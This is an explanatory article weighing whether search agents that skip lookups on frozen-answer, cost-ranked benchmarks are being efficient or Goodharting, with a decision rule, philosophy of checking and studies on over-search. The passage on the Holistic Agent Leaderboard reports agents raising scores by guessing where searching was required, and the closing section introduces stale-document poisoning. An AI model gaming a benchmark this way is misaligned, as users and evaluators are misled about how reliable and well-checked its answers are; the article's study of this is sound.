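# Skipping Lookups on Static Benchmarks: Legitimate Efficiency or Goodharting?

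## Agents, lookups and cost-ranked benchmarks

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. A program around the model carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. A search agent can answer a question by making a lookup, which is a call to a search engine, database or web page. It can also answer from parametric memory, meaning whatever the model can state from its trained weights alone. Lookups cost money and take time. Many tests for comparing agents have fixed answers, and several public rankings now show each agent's cost as well as its accuracy. On such a test, an agent does best by skipping the lookup when the model can already give the correct answer from memory. People disagree about whether this is sensible economy or a way of raising scores while making agents less reliable.

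### How a search agent decides

A model gets its parametric memory in training, when developers adjust its weights until it predicts a very large body of text well. It can usually recall facts that appear often in that text, but often can't recall obscure ones. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing, and providers usually publish it. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-4o Search Preview*, an older model built for web search, gives 1 October 2023. That model would need a lookup to answer a question about an event in 2024. If a fact changed in 2024, the model still has an answer, but nothing in the weights marks it as out of date.

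Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes rankings, documents a typical search agent loop. The program sends the model a question and a description of three tools: one runs a web search, one fetches a page, and one, called "finish", submits the final answer. The model replies with a tool call. If it calls the search tool, the program runs the query, adds up to ten results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model can then search again in different words, open one of the pages, or finish. It has 25 turns, and it scores zero on a task if it never calls "finish".

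A model decides to look something up by producing text, so the decision depends on its training, its instructions and what the conversation already contains. Search tools that providers build into their own services also leave the choice to the model. When Anthropic added web search to the Claude API, The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research* described Claude as judging when a search makes sense, writing the queries and answering with links to its sources. Developers can still limit the number of searches per request, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, and a tester can remove the tools altogether, which makes the test closed-book.

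### How a static benchmark works

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions whose reference answers (the answers that count as correct) nobody updates. One example is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024 with 4,326 questions. According to *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company hired people to browse the web and write short factual questions. Each question needed a single, indisputable answer that should not change over time, and most had to make one of two OpenAI models of the day give a false answer. A second person then checked the work independently.

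Scoring is mostly automatic. A grading model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The third grade exists because declining to answer does less damage than making something up. Some later tests reflect this in their main score. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, correct answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged.

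The questions can be very obscure. Artificial Analysis illustrates its recall test with a question about where the jazz trio hired to play at the Debutante Ball comes from in Karen Russell's short story "St. Lucy's Home for Girls Raised by Wolves". The answer is West Toowoomba. If a model learned that detail in training, a search adds nothing, because the text of a published story won't change.

There are good reasons to freeze the answers. A score from March and a score from November are comparable only if the questions and the answer key have stayed the same, and a fixed key lets a grading model mark thousands of responses cheaply. The price is a restriction on subject matter. If every answer has to hold still, the authors must leave out prices, office-holders, software versions and anything else that moves. (Live benchmarks, which their makers rebuild regularly from recent facts, exist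 to fill that gap.)

### Accuracy against cost

A cost-ranked leaderboard plots each agent's accuracy against its cost in dollars or in tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. The agents worth considering lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other agent does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* reports results on GAIA, a set of questions that call for both web search and reasoning. Agents running Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3 both reached 28.48% accuracy, but the first cost $1,306.85 and the second $13.19, so nobody choosing on these two measures would take the first. An agent running DeepSeek R1 reached 24.85% for $11.10. The choice between the two DeepSeek agents depends on the buyer's budget.

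The case for ranking agents by cost as well as accuracy goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). At the time, developers mostly reported only accuracy, which Kapoor and colleagues argued misleads even readers who do not care about cost. Language models are partly random, so an agent can raise its score just by trying again. AlphaCode, a programming system, went from near zero accuracy to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A ranking by accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether an agent scored higher because it was better designed or because more money was spent running it.

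The Princeton group tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared three complex published agents with some simple baselines. One baseline reran the model up to five times when its code failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best agent. LATS, one of the three agents, cost more than 50 times as much as this baseline.

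Kapoor and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of benchmark reader. Dollar costs are unhelpful to a researcher who wants to know which training method works, because prices fall and large providers get economies of scale. But a company choosing an agent to deploy needs to know the dollar cost, and proxies such as parameter count can mislead it.

None of this was an argument for fewer lookups. One of the paper's experiments tuned prompts for cost as well as accuracy on HotPotQA, whose questions need several Wikipedia articles. This cut the running cost by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy. An agent succeeded on a question only if it retrieved all the right documents, so one that skipped retrieval would have failed every question. A benchmark can count cost and still require lookups if its score depends on them, but most question-answering benchmarks score only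 the final answer.

The same group then built a leaderboard on these principles. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was there in seven. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the frontier three times when the group counted tokens, but only once when they counted dollars.

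They also read the agents' logs with another model's help. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, some agents gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns when the task required them to search. Across three benchmarks, agents that explicitly verified a result, for instance by cross-referencing search results, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. The second finding is only a correlation, and part of the reason may be that agents find it easier to check their work on tasks that are going well. Still, the two findings together suggest that agents can raise their accuracy scores by guessing even where checking would generally help.

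The Princeton leaderboard has paused its updates with new models, but the format has spread. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) added per-task metrics to its Intelligence Index, a weighted average over many tests, and it now plots the index against average cost per task. AA-Omniscience, run without tools, carries 15% of the weight in the current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm also reports model launches in these terms. Its November headline for Gemini 4 Neon was a small gain in intelligence at about 17% lower cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Arena, which ranks agents on tasks from real users, also publishes a Pareto frontier.

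Artificial Analysis has a separate index for search, which measures how much lookups raise a model's score and what they cost. It runs one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on three sets of questions, first without search and then with each of a range of commercial search services. In the data of 27 November 2026, the model scored 33 without search, at $2.92 per 1,000 tasks, and 86 with the best service, at $36.73, of which $30.02 was search fees. Search more than doubled the score but made the run nearly thirteen times as expensive. These are hard questions, though, and two of the three sets consist of problems that people wrote to require searching. The gain per dollar would be much smaller on questions that the model could already answer.

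### How much the rankings can show

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) uses the public logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to test whether accuracy improves at each step along a cost-accuracy frontier, from one agent to the next more expensive one. Across seven benchmarks, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero in 27 of 35 steps. This was true of nine of the eleven steps on GAIA and AssistantBench, the two benchmarks that involve web research.

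Much of the trouble comes from the small number of tasks. When two agents attempt the same n tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose there are m such tasks and the same agent solves all of them. The exact test then gives p = 2 × (1/2)^m, which first falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 at m = 6, so no gap smaller than 6/n can be statistically significant. The study used 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a software repair benchmark, which makes the minimum gap 12.5 percentage points. In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, so the gap must be larger still. One agent that cost $34.16 trailed the $170.78 leader by 14.6 points, and the difference was not significant. Srinivasan and Menzies caution that this doesn't make the two equal, and the cheaper agent may well be worse by an amount that matters.

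Some of the published costs are also wrong. When the study recomputed spending from token logs and a standard price list, the published figure was typically right (the median ratio was 1.00), but in the worst case the leaderboard listed $489.29, 11.7 times the recomputed $41.76. In that case's logs, cached tokens, which providers bill at a discount, appear to have been counted twice. Another 16 runs were listed at five times the correct cost because they used a price list from before a large price cut.

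On GAIA's 165 tasks, an agent would need a true advantage of about 13 points to have an 80% chance of showing it, so a gain of a few points from careful checking would usually be indistinguishable from noise. But the tokens spent on checking add to the measured cost of every task. If developers choose agents from cost-ranked benchmarks, they will tend to see the cost of a lookup more clearly than its benefit.

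### The price of one lookup

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the usual token price for the text they return. OpenAI charges the same. Google gives 5,000 free searches a month on its Gemini 3 models, then charges $14 per 1,000.

Take 1,000 short questions, each with 100 tokens of input and 200 tokens of output, and suppose that a lookup brings back 2,500 tokens, which is Anthropic's figure for an average web page. The lengths of the question and answer are assumptions, and the sum ignores small overheads such as the instructions for the tool. At Anthropic's prices for three of its models, from the cheapest to the most expensive of them, the bill is:

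| Model | No lookup | One lookup each, tokens only | One lookup each, with search fee | Full cost as a multiple of no lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.11 | $0.36 | $10.36 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.20 | $7.20 | $17.20 | 7.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.80 | $28.80 | $38.80 | 4.4 |

A lookup costs only one to three cents, but that can be very expensive relative to the answer it supports, especially on a small model, where the search fee is nearly the whole bill. The estimate probably understates the amount of text retrieved. OpenAI bills a flat 8,000 tokens per search for two of its older models, which would bring the total to $28.20 at Sonnet's prices. A model that reasons at length before answering costs more to run with or without a lookup, so the lookup raises its cost by a smaller multiple.

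A developer's incentive to skip lookups also depends on which costs a leaderboard counts. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* recomputes costs from tokens alone, excluding external tools, and on that basis one lookup multiplies the cost by about 3.3 on all three models. The search index at Artificial Analysis includes tool fees. This gives a cheap model that answers from memory a far larger advantage, so a developer who wants to rank well has a stronger reason to train it not to search.

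On one view, skipping the lookup is legitimate, because a fact that does not change needs no check and an agent that answers from memory gives the same correct answer at lower cost. On the opposing view, benchmarks with frozen answers favour agents that stop checking altogether, which does harm as soon as the facts change. This view treats the problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a score loses its value as a guide once people optimise for it.

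## When answering from memory is the right decision

An agent that skips a lookup is certain to save a little time and compute, but it risks giving a wrong answer. Simple decision theory supports skipping the lookup for facts that don't change, but only if the model learned them reliably.

### The lookup rule

An answer from memory can be wrong because the model never learned the fact, or because the fact has changed since. Let k be the chance that the model had the right answer at its knowledge cutoff, and s the chance that the answer is still the same today. Memory is then right with probability k·s. (This ignores the odd case in which a model was wrong about the old answer and happens to give the new one.)

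The value of s depends on r, the average number of times the true answer changes per year. If changes come at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of no change in t years is s = exp(−r·t). With r = 0.1, or one change a decade on average, s is 0.90 after one year and 0.61 after five. With r = 0, s stays at 1.

A lookup is right with probability q, which is below 1 because web pages can be wrong and agents can misread them. It costs c, including fees, tokens and the user's waiting time. If a wrong answer costs L, then answering from memory has an expected cost of (1 − k·s)·L, while looking the answer up has an expected cost of c + (1 − q)·L. The lookup is the cheaper choice when

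(q − k·s)·L > c

The left side is the user's expected benefit from fewer errors. Dividing c by (q − k·s) gives the break-even severity of an error, above which the lookup is worthwhile. If memory is at least as reliable as the lookup, there is no break-even point, and the agent should never look the answer up.

### Three facts, one year after the cutoff

Suppose a model learned three facts equally well, with k = 0.98. Suppose also that q = 0.97, a lookup costs one cent, and a year has passed since the cutoff. The change rates are round numbers for illustration.

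| Fact | Changes per year (r) | Chance that memory is right (k·s) | Look up if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a treaty | 0 | 0.98 | (never look up) |
| Holder of an office | 0.1 | 0.887 | 12 cents |
| Price of a product | 2 | 0.133 | 1.2 cents |

A wrong name in a letter or a news article would usually cost more than twelve cents, so for most practical purposes the agent should check who holds an office, even though its memory is right almost nine times in ten.

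The result for the treaty is fragile because it depends on the lookup being one percentage point less reliable than memory. If q were 0.99, the agent should look the date up whenever an error costs more than a dollar. If the treaty is obscure, so that k is only 0.90, the break-even point with the original q falls to 14 cents, close to the figure for the officeholder. A change rate of zero therefore doesn't justify skipping the lookup unless the model has also learned the fact well.

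Solving the rule for time shows that memory remains the better choice until t = ln(k/(q − c/L))/r. If an error costs $1, that is about 75 days after the cutoff for the officeholder and just under four days for the price. Assuming a steady rate is crude for officeholders, since many leave on dates fixed years ahead. An agent that knows the election calendar can keep s near 1 until the vote and cut it sharply afterwards.

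### What a frozen answer key leaves out

On a static benchmark, s = 1 for every question, even if the world changes. Each error also loses the same number of points, usually one, so L is the same for every question. The agent should then look up an answer when q − k exceeds c/L. The treaty, the officeholder and the price all have k = 0.98, so an agent that wants a good score with few lookups should answer all three from memory.

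Such a test can still teach an agent or its developer to tell apart the facts the model learned and those it didn't. But it gives them no reason to distinguish selective from indiscriminate skipping. In selective skipping, the agent skips lookups only when its memory is likely to be right and still current, while in indiscriminate skipping it ignores whether the fact may have changed.

Static benchmarks also count every error equally, although getting a minister's name wrong does almost no harm in a pub quiz and a good deal on a legal notice. A leaderboard that counts only accuracy in effect treats search as free (c = 0), so an agent should search whenever search is more reliable than memory. A cost-ranked leaderboard leaves readers to choose L, the cost of an error, but each comparison between two agents implies a break-even value. In the Artificial Analysis search index, the best search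 service added 53 points for an extra $33.81 per 1,000 tasks. Assuming each point means one more correct answer per hundred, search was worth buying for anyone who loses more than about 6.4 cents per error.

### The value of information

The rule is a special case of what decision analysts call the value of information. In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) argued that Shannon's theory of communication could not measure this value because it deals only in probabilities. By Shannon's measure, news of losing all your money and news of whale steak for supper carry the same information if the two events are equally likely.

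Howard instead asked what a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant. In his example, a company bids for a contract knowing only that its own cost is between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid is between 0 and 2. Its best bid earns 27/96 on average. Learning its own cost first would raise that by only 1/96, but learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, because the company could then choose whether to win the contract. Learning both would raise it by 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains, so an agent that evaluates lookups one at a time can undervalue a pair of them.

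No real test can be worth more than a clairvoyant's answer. For a search agent, a clairvoyant lookup has q = 1, so any lookup is worth at most (1 − k·s)·L. In the officeholder example, that limit is about 11% of the loss from an error.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) credits David Blackwell's 1951 work with the idea that information has value relative to a decision and the actions it makes possible. If the user would do the same thing whatever the answer, L is zero and the agent should skip the lookup, however poor its memory. The rule assumes a user who cares only about average losses. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* separates this risk-neutral measure from those for people who are sensitive to risk. Someone who would accept a higher average loss to avoid a large one should check sooner than the rule suggests.

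Woodard (2022) notes in *Why Double-Check?* that Blackwell and I. J. Good both showed that gathering free information is always the best choice in expectation. The treaty case seems to conflict with this theorem, because with q = 0.97 and k·s = 0.98 the agent does worse after a lookup even when the lookup is free. But the theorem assumes a reasoner who weighs new evidence correctly against what it already believes. An agent can fall short of that by giving up a correct memory for a wrong web page, and experiments have found that lookups can mislead models in this way.

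### The bank cases

*The Intuitive Basis for Contextualism* (Pynn, 2016) quotes in full two versions of a trip to the bank that the philosopher Keith DeRose described in 1992. DeRose and his wife plan to deposit their paychecks on a Friday afternoon, but the lines are long. He suggests coming back on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and the bank was open until noon. In the low-stakes version, nothing important depends on when they deposit the money, and he says he knows the bank will be open. In the high-stakes version, they have written a large check that will bounce unless the money is in the account before Monday. He is just as confident that the bank will be open, but he says he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure.

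The lookup rule explains the change in behaviour. His memory is equally likely to be right in both versions. Suppose it is 98% reliable, asking inside would settle the matter, and going in takes a dollar's worth of time. The break-even cost of an error is then $50. A wasted drive on Saturday costs less than that, and a bounced check could easily cost more.

DeRose also concluded that the same evidence can make "I know" true in one conversation and false in another, a view called contextualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, the usual version holds that the standard for knowing rises with the stakes or with the seriousness of the doubts being considered. Survey support for this is mixed. Pynn reports one survey in which agreement with both of DeRose's claims averaged about 4 on a seven-point scale, and a later one in which people accepted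 both. In a third, people accepted nearly everything, including the opposite claims. The lookup rule doesn't depend on whether contextualism is right, because it concerns when to check, not whether to call the state of mind before checking "knowledge".

The two stories differ in more than their stakes. In the low-stakes version, his wife worries that lots of banks are closed on Saturdays, and he can answer her because he remembers a Saturday visit. In the high-stakes version, she worries that banks change their hours, and he can't rule that out with a memory from two weeks ago. In the terms of the rule, she doubts k in the first version and s in the second. A language model is often in the second position, with good reason to trust what it learned but no evidence about what has happened since.

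*Against Contextualism* (2013) describes a challenge from Kent Bach and Jennifer Nagel, who question whether the man's confidence could stay the same once so much depends on the answer. For a search agent, high stakes are a reason to require more certainty before answering, but they are not evidence that the memory is wrong. If an agent lowered its stated confidence whenever a user mentioned something important, it might check at the right times, but its confidence would no longer match how often it is right.

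### Knowing something and still checking it

The argument for skipping lookups is appealing partly because of the idea that nobody needs to look up what they already know. Philosophers disagree about how far this is true of people.

In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) considers someone who checks the stove, leaves the house, and keeps coming back to check it again. She looks for a fault in the person's reasoning, apart from the wasted time. She argues that anyone who is really inquiring has suspended judgment, so a person who re-checks has reopened a question they had settled. Often there is nothing wrong with that. Even if doctors know which arm to amputate, the patient hopes they will look at the chart first. But evidence can become so good that suspending judgment is no longer reasonable. Someone who has just been chatting with Joe at a party can't reasonably be agnostic about whether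 he is there. Friedman holds that checking again past that point is a mistake, even if it would add to the evidence.

Woodard argues that inquiry does not require suspending judgment, and that people can still know something while they check it. Otherwise, a well-prepared student who finished an exam early would lose her knowledge while checking her answers, but a classmate with no time to check would keep his. Woodard gives six reasons for checking what one knows, including greater certainty, a belief that will survive contrary evidence, and protection against errors that the first method could not catch. Her example of the last is a team of biologists who know from light microscopy that blood platelets contain dense bodies, and look again with an electron microscope because it relies on different physical processes.

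That reason applies directly to search agents. A web page can show what changed after the model's cutoff. Asking the model again is much less useful because it will usually give the same outdated answer. Friedman similarly suggests that repeatedly checking the same stove dial soon stops providing new information.

The dispute is most difficult for theories that make knowledge depend on what is at stake. Woodard discusses a traveller who believes that the Manhattan train leaves from platform A. He prefers to check because checking would be even less inconvenient than taking the wrong train, which would itself be a minor inconvenience. On one such theory, this means he doesn't know which platform is right. Weatherson, who defends a theory of this kind, writes in *Inquiry* (2024) that one of the most serious objections is Jessica Brown's point that people often know something and should check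 it anyway. In reply, he grants that double-checking can be reasonable, since an inquirer may have good reason to set aside some of what he knows.

Friedman, Woodard and Weatherson all allow that someone who knows an answer can have good reason to check it. So even if a model knows when a treaty was signed, it does not follow that the agent should skip the lookup. That also depends on how much effort checking takes and how bad a mistake would be, as it does for the traveller.

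Woodard excludes checking done only to reassure someone else, as when a woman who is certain that she bought cinema tickets looks for the confirmation to reassure a friend. Search agents do this kind of checking all the time, since users often want a source for reassurance, but the lookup rule doesn't count the source's value to them. If a link is worth v to the user, v should be added to the left side of the inequality. With an error cost of $1, a link worth more than two cents would justify looking up even the treaty.

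### Estimating k

An obvious objection to the rule is that an agent does not know its own k and s. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) addresses k. It gives a correct answer from memory a reward of 1, a correct answer after one retrieval a reward of γ (between 0 and 1), and a wrong answer nothing. The agent should therefore retrieve when p_ret·γ ≥ p_da, where p_ret and p_da are its chances of being right after retrieval and when answering directly. In the notation above, that is q·γ ≥ k·s. This is the same rule with a discount in place of a fee, equivalent to c = (1 − γ)·q·L.

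To estimate p_da, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected the figure using isotonic regression. This method uses a set of validation questions to map each level of stated confidence to the model's actual accuracy at that level, assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. For p_ret, they measured a single number on the validation questions and applied it to every question. The agent receives both estimates in its prompt and decides for itself.

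The first experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could reason about the trade-off between checking and guessing. One of three boxes holds a prize. The model can guess, which ends the game, or open a box to check it, which multiplies the final reward by γ. The best policy is to guess once the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. The model followed this policy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting, in 23% when it didn't have the probabilities, and in 20% when it had them but couldn't reason first. In one game of the last kind, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28 and γ was 0.2, so guessing the second box immediately would have had an expected reward of 0.68. The model opened the least likely box first, then the second, and ended with a reward of 0.04.

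The main test used 1,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts:

| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no reasoning first | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides after reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

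A model that decided for itself which questions to look up, without estimates of its own reliability, did clearly better than either fixed policy. Giving it the estimates added only 0.010, which could be chance in a sample this size. The estimates did make the model more responsive to the price of retrieval, so it retrieved much more often when the price was low.

Ding and colleagues penalized retrieval heavily in this test. They drew γ at random between 0.1 and 0.65, so a retrieval took away at least 35% of the value of a correct answer. If a lookup costs one cent, that corresponds to errors costing only about two to five cents. Always retrieving beats never retrieving once γ is above 0.39 (0.226 divided by 0.578). That threshold is close to the middle of the range, so the two fixed policies scored about the same. If an error cost a dollar, always retrieving would have won easily on questions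 this obscure. The experiment is good evidence that rough sorting works, but it provides little evidence about how often a real agent should skip lookups.

The method does not estimate s. Its correction compares the model's confidence with a fixed set of answers, so it accounts for what the model never learned but not for what has changed since. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an agent with a rule of the same form, which weighs expected information gain against cost and assigns no cost to using the model's own memory. The agent judges whether it needs a lookup partly from the model's internal uncertainty, which may well be low for a fact that the model learned thoroughly but that has since changed. When Qwen3-8B decided for itself, it tended to retrieve only if it could not recall a plausible answer, and a model can recall an outdated answer as easily as a current one.

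To estimate s, an agent needs today's date, its training cutoff and a rough idea of how often facts of that kind change. A developer can put all of this in the prompt. Even a coarse division into fixed, slow-changing and fast-changing facts would distinguish the three examples above.

Confidently wrong estimates do more harm than having no information. In a second task, agents had to guess the format of a data file from its name or give up some reward to test it. The average reward was 0.269 with learned estimates of the format, which were right 67% of the time. It was 0.251 with either noisier estimates or no information, and 0.203 when the estimates were 95% confident in a wrong option. Ding and colleagues read the gradual decline as a sign that rough estimates are good enough, but in their own results an agent trained without any estimates scored 0.259, slightly more than the one with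 noisy estimates.

### Always, never or sometimes

The three facts from earlier show how accurate the sorting has to be. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 questions one year after its cutoff: 800 about fixed facts like the treaty, 150 about officeholders and 50 about prices. An error costs $1 and a lookup costs one cent. The table gives the expected total cost of errors and lookups, first with current answers and then with the answers frozen at the cutoff, as on a static benchmark.

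| Policy | Current answers | Frozen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never look up | $76 | $20 |
| Always look up | $40 | $40 |
| Look up officeholders and prices only | $24 | $24 |
| The same, but wrong about 20% of each kind | $38 | $26 |

With current answers, the agent that sorts with a 20% error rate barely beats the one that always checks, and at 23% it would lose its advantage. How accurate the sorting must be depends heavily on the cost of an error. If an error cost only 10 cents, never looking anything up ($7.64) would be cheaper than always looking things up ($13).

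The kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. At an error cost of $1, a needless lookup of a treaty date wastes about two cents, while answering a price question from memory adds 83 cents to the expected cost. An agent that needlessly checks 40% of the fixed facts but fails to check only 5% of the others makes the wrong choice on a third of all questions, yet its total cost is $33, less than that of the agent with a 20% mistake rate. An agent that is unsure whether a fact may have changed should therefore usually look it up.

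The agent that never looks anything up has by far the highest cost of the four with current answers but the lowest with frozen ones, where even perfect sorting seems to waste $4. If anything, the frozen column overstates the accuracy of lookups. It assumes that they match the answer key 97% of the time, but an agent that finds the new officeholder's name would lose the point.

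## The evidence that many lookups are wasted or harmful

The lookup rule shows when an agent should skip a lookup, but not how often the occasion arises. Those who think that agents search too much can argue from three premises:

1. Where a model knows a fact that does not change, a lookup adds cost and no accuracy.
2. Lookups can make answers worse.
3. Models can tell well enough when they don't need a lookup.

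If all three premises hold, skipping is good practice, and a benchmark that rewards it does no harm. In the rule's notation, the first premise describes facts with s = 1 and k at least as high as q. The second is that q can be well below k, and the third is that an agent can recognise such cases. The first follows directly from the rule, so experiments are useful mainly for showing how common such lookups are. The third matters most, because without it an agent can't use the argument to decide which lookups to skip.

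### Lookups that add cost but no accuracy

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University built a test for over-search, meaning lookups that do not improve the answer. The test has 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The other half ask about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), assume something false (how many eggs tigers lay) or leave out something essential (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). The researchers matched the two halves for length and similarity of meaning so that a model could not easily tell them apart by style. The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, for example by admitting ignorance or asking what the user means.

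Nine models took the test without a search tool and then with up to ten searches per question of a Wikipedia snapshot from August 2025. The study measures cost as

tokens per correct answer = Σ(g + 0.25·x + 500·n) / number of correct responses

where g is the number of tokens the model generates on a question, x the number it reads and n the number of searches. The sum covers every question, including those the model gets wrong, and a correct abstention counts as a correct response. The averages were:

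| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correct answer | 382 | 765 |

Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight models, abstention fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and it rose slightly for Kimi-K2.

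The doubling in cost, however, is probably an underestimate. Xie and colleagues derive the weight of 500 from a price of $5 per 1,000 searches and GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. Six of the models made an average of 0.62 searches on each question they got right, so using 8,300 instead of 500 would add nearly 5,000 tokens to the cost of each correct answer, and search would then multiply the cost by more than ten.

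On answerable questions, though, search clearly helped. It helped less where models already knew more, which supports the first premise. Search added 19.5 points in the group of questions where models got 40.7% right from memory, and 6.8 points in the group where they got 73.8% right.

The researchers also estimated how many searches were superfluous. For each question that a model got right, they removed its searches one at a time from the end and had it answer from what was left. They took the smallest number that still gave a correct answer as the number needed. The six models made 0.62 searches per question and needed 0.36, so about 41% of their searches were superfluous. But this estimate relies on hindsight. If a model is fairly sure of a date, checks it and turns out to be right, the search counts as superfluous, even when the lookup rule would have recommended it. The estimate also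 leaves out every question that the model got wrong.

Repeated searching is easier to criticise. The researchers varied the maximum number of searches for one model, o4-mini, and averaged its scores on the two halves of the test. It scored 57.4% with no search, 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three. It did no better with any higher limit, up to 19, while tokens per correct answer rose from 722 to 9,120. (The main experiment recorded only 1,020 for the same model with a limit of ten, so the shape of this curve is more trustworthy than its height.)

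In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the 2025 Wikipedia with a copy from 2018, and accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%. Nearly all the answers must therefore have been stable. That makes the study a fair test of the first premise, which concerns only stable facts, but it provides no evidence about skipping lookups for facts that change.

All nine models came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones know more. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and a grading model scored the factual accuracy of the descriptions from 0 to 1. Searching every time raised the scores of the six open-weight models by between 0.11 and 0.20, but raised GPT-5.5's only from 0.85 to 0.86. The average lookup therefore barely improved a strong model's accuracy on subjects that people commonly ask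 about.

But the subject matters at least as much as the model. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated questions from recent Wikipedia articles and the sources they cite. Retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy from 48.4% to 81.4% when the sources dated from 2024, and from 30.4% to 83.5% when they dated from 2025. The model did about equally well on both years with retrieval, but much worse on the later one from memory.

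### Lookups that make answers worse

Search both helped and hurt GPT-OSS-120B, one of the open-weight models. Wu and colleagues sorted its 500 descriptions into low, middle and high groups by score. Of the 150 that scored high without search, 48 dropped to a lower group with it. Of the other 350, 154 moved up and 8 moved down. Search therefore helped nearly three times as often as it hurt, but most of the drops were among descriptions that already scored high. Some of those drops may be due to chance, since any group selected for high scores tends to score a little lower when measured again.

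The developer's instructions sometimes cause the damage. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that was about six points more accurate with no retrieved text than with clean retrieved text. It could answer from memory that Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when retrieval missed the relevant passage, it replied that it lacked the information. Its instructions were to answer only from the supplied text. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. A different prompt might well have prevented this.

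Small models seem to have a more basic problem using what they retrieve. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters lost 42 points on questions it had answered correctly from memory, even when the researchers gave it the right passage. With ordinary search results, it lost 51. The test required an exact match with the reference answer, so some of the losses could be correct answers worded differently. Larger models are better at keeping correct answers. Do and colleagues found that models that knew the right answer mostly kept it when retrieval returned the wrong documents. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) also reports large differences between models in how often retrieval suppresses a correct memory.

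Merely offering a model a tool can hurt its performance. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) paired 500 questions that models could answer from memory with a related but unneeded tool. Across six models, the share of questions answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. This is a reason to be careful about which tools an agent has, but it gives little support to the second premise, because most of that model's failures involved no call.

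The harm to abstention in the Apple and Duke study plausibly arises because people seldom write about what nobody knows, so a search on an unanswerable question tends to return text that seems to support some answer. Models abstained only 16–20% of the time when every retrieved document pointed to an answer, but 89–99% of the time when every document suggested that there was none. Much of this harm can be avoided without giving up search. Telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised their abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut tokens per correct answer by about a quarter, though they scored 1.5 points lower on answerable questions.

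### Outdated pages

An outdated page can make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. For each reversal, the researchers prepared two short documents from official sources, one with the current answer and one with the old. They counted a model as poisoned only if it answered correctly without a document and wrongly after seeing the old one.

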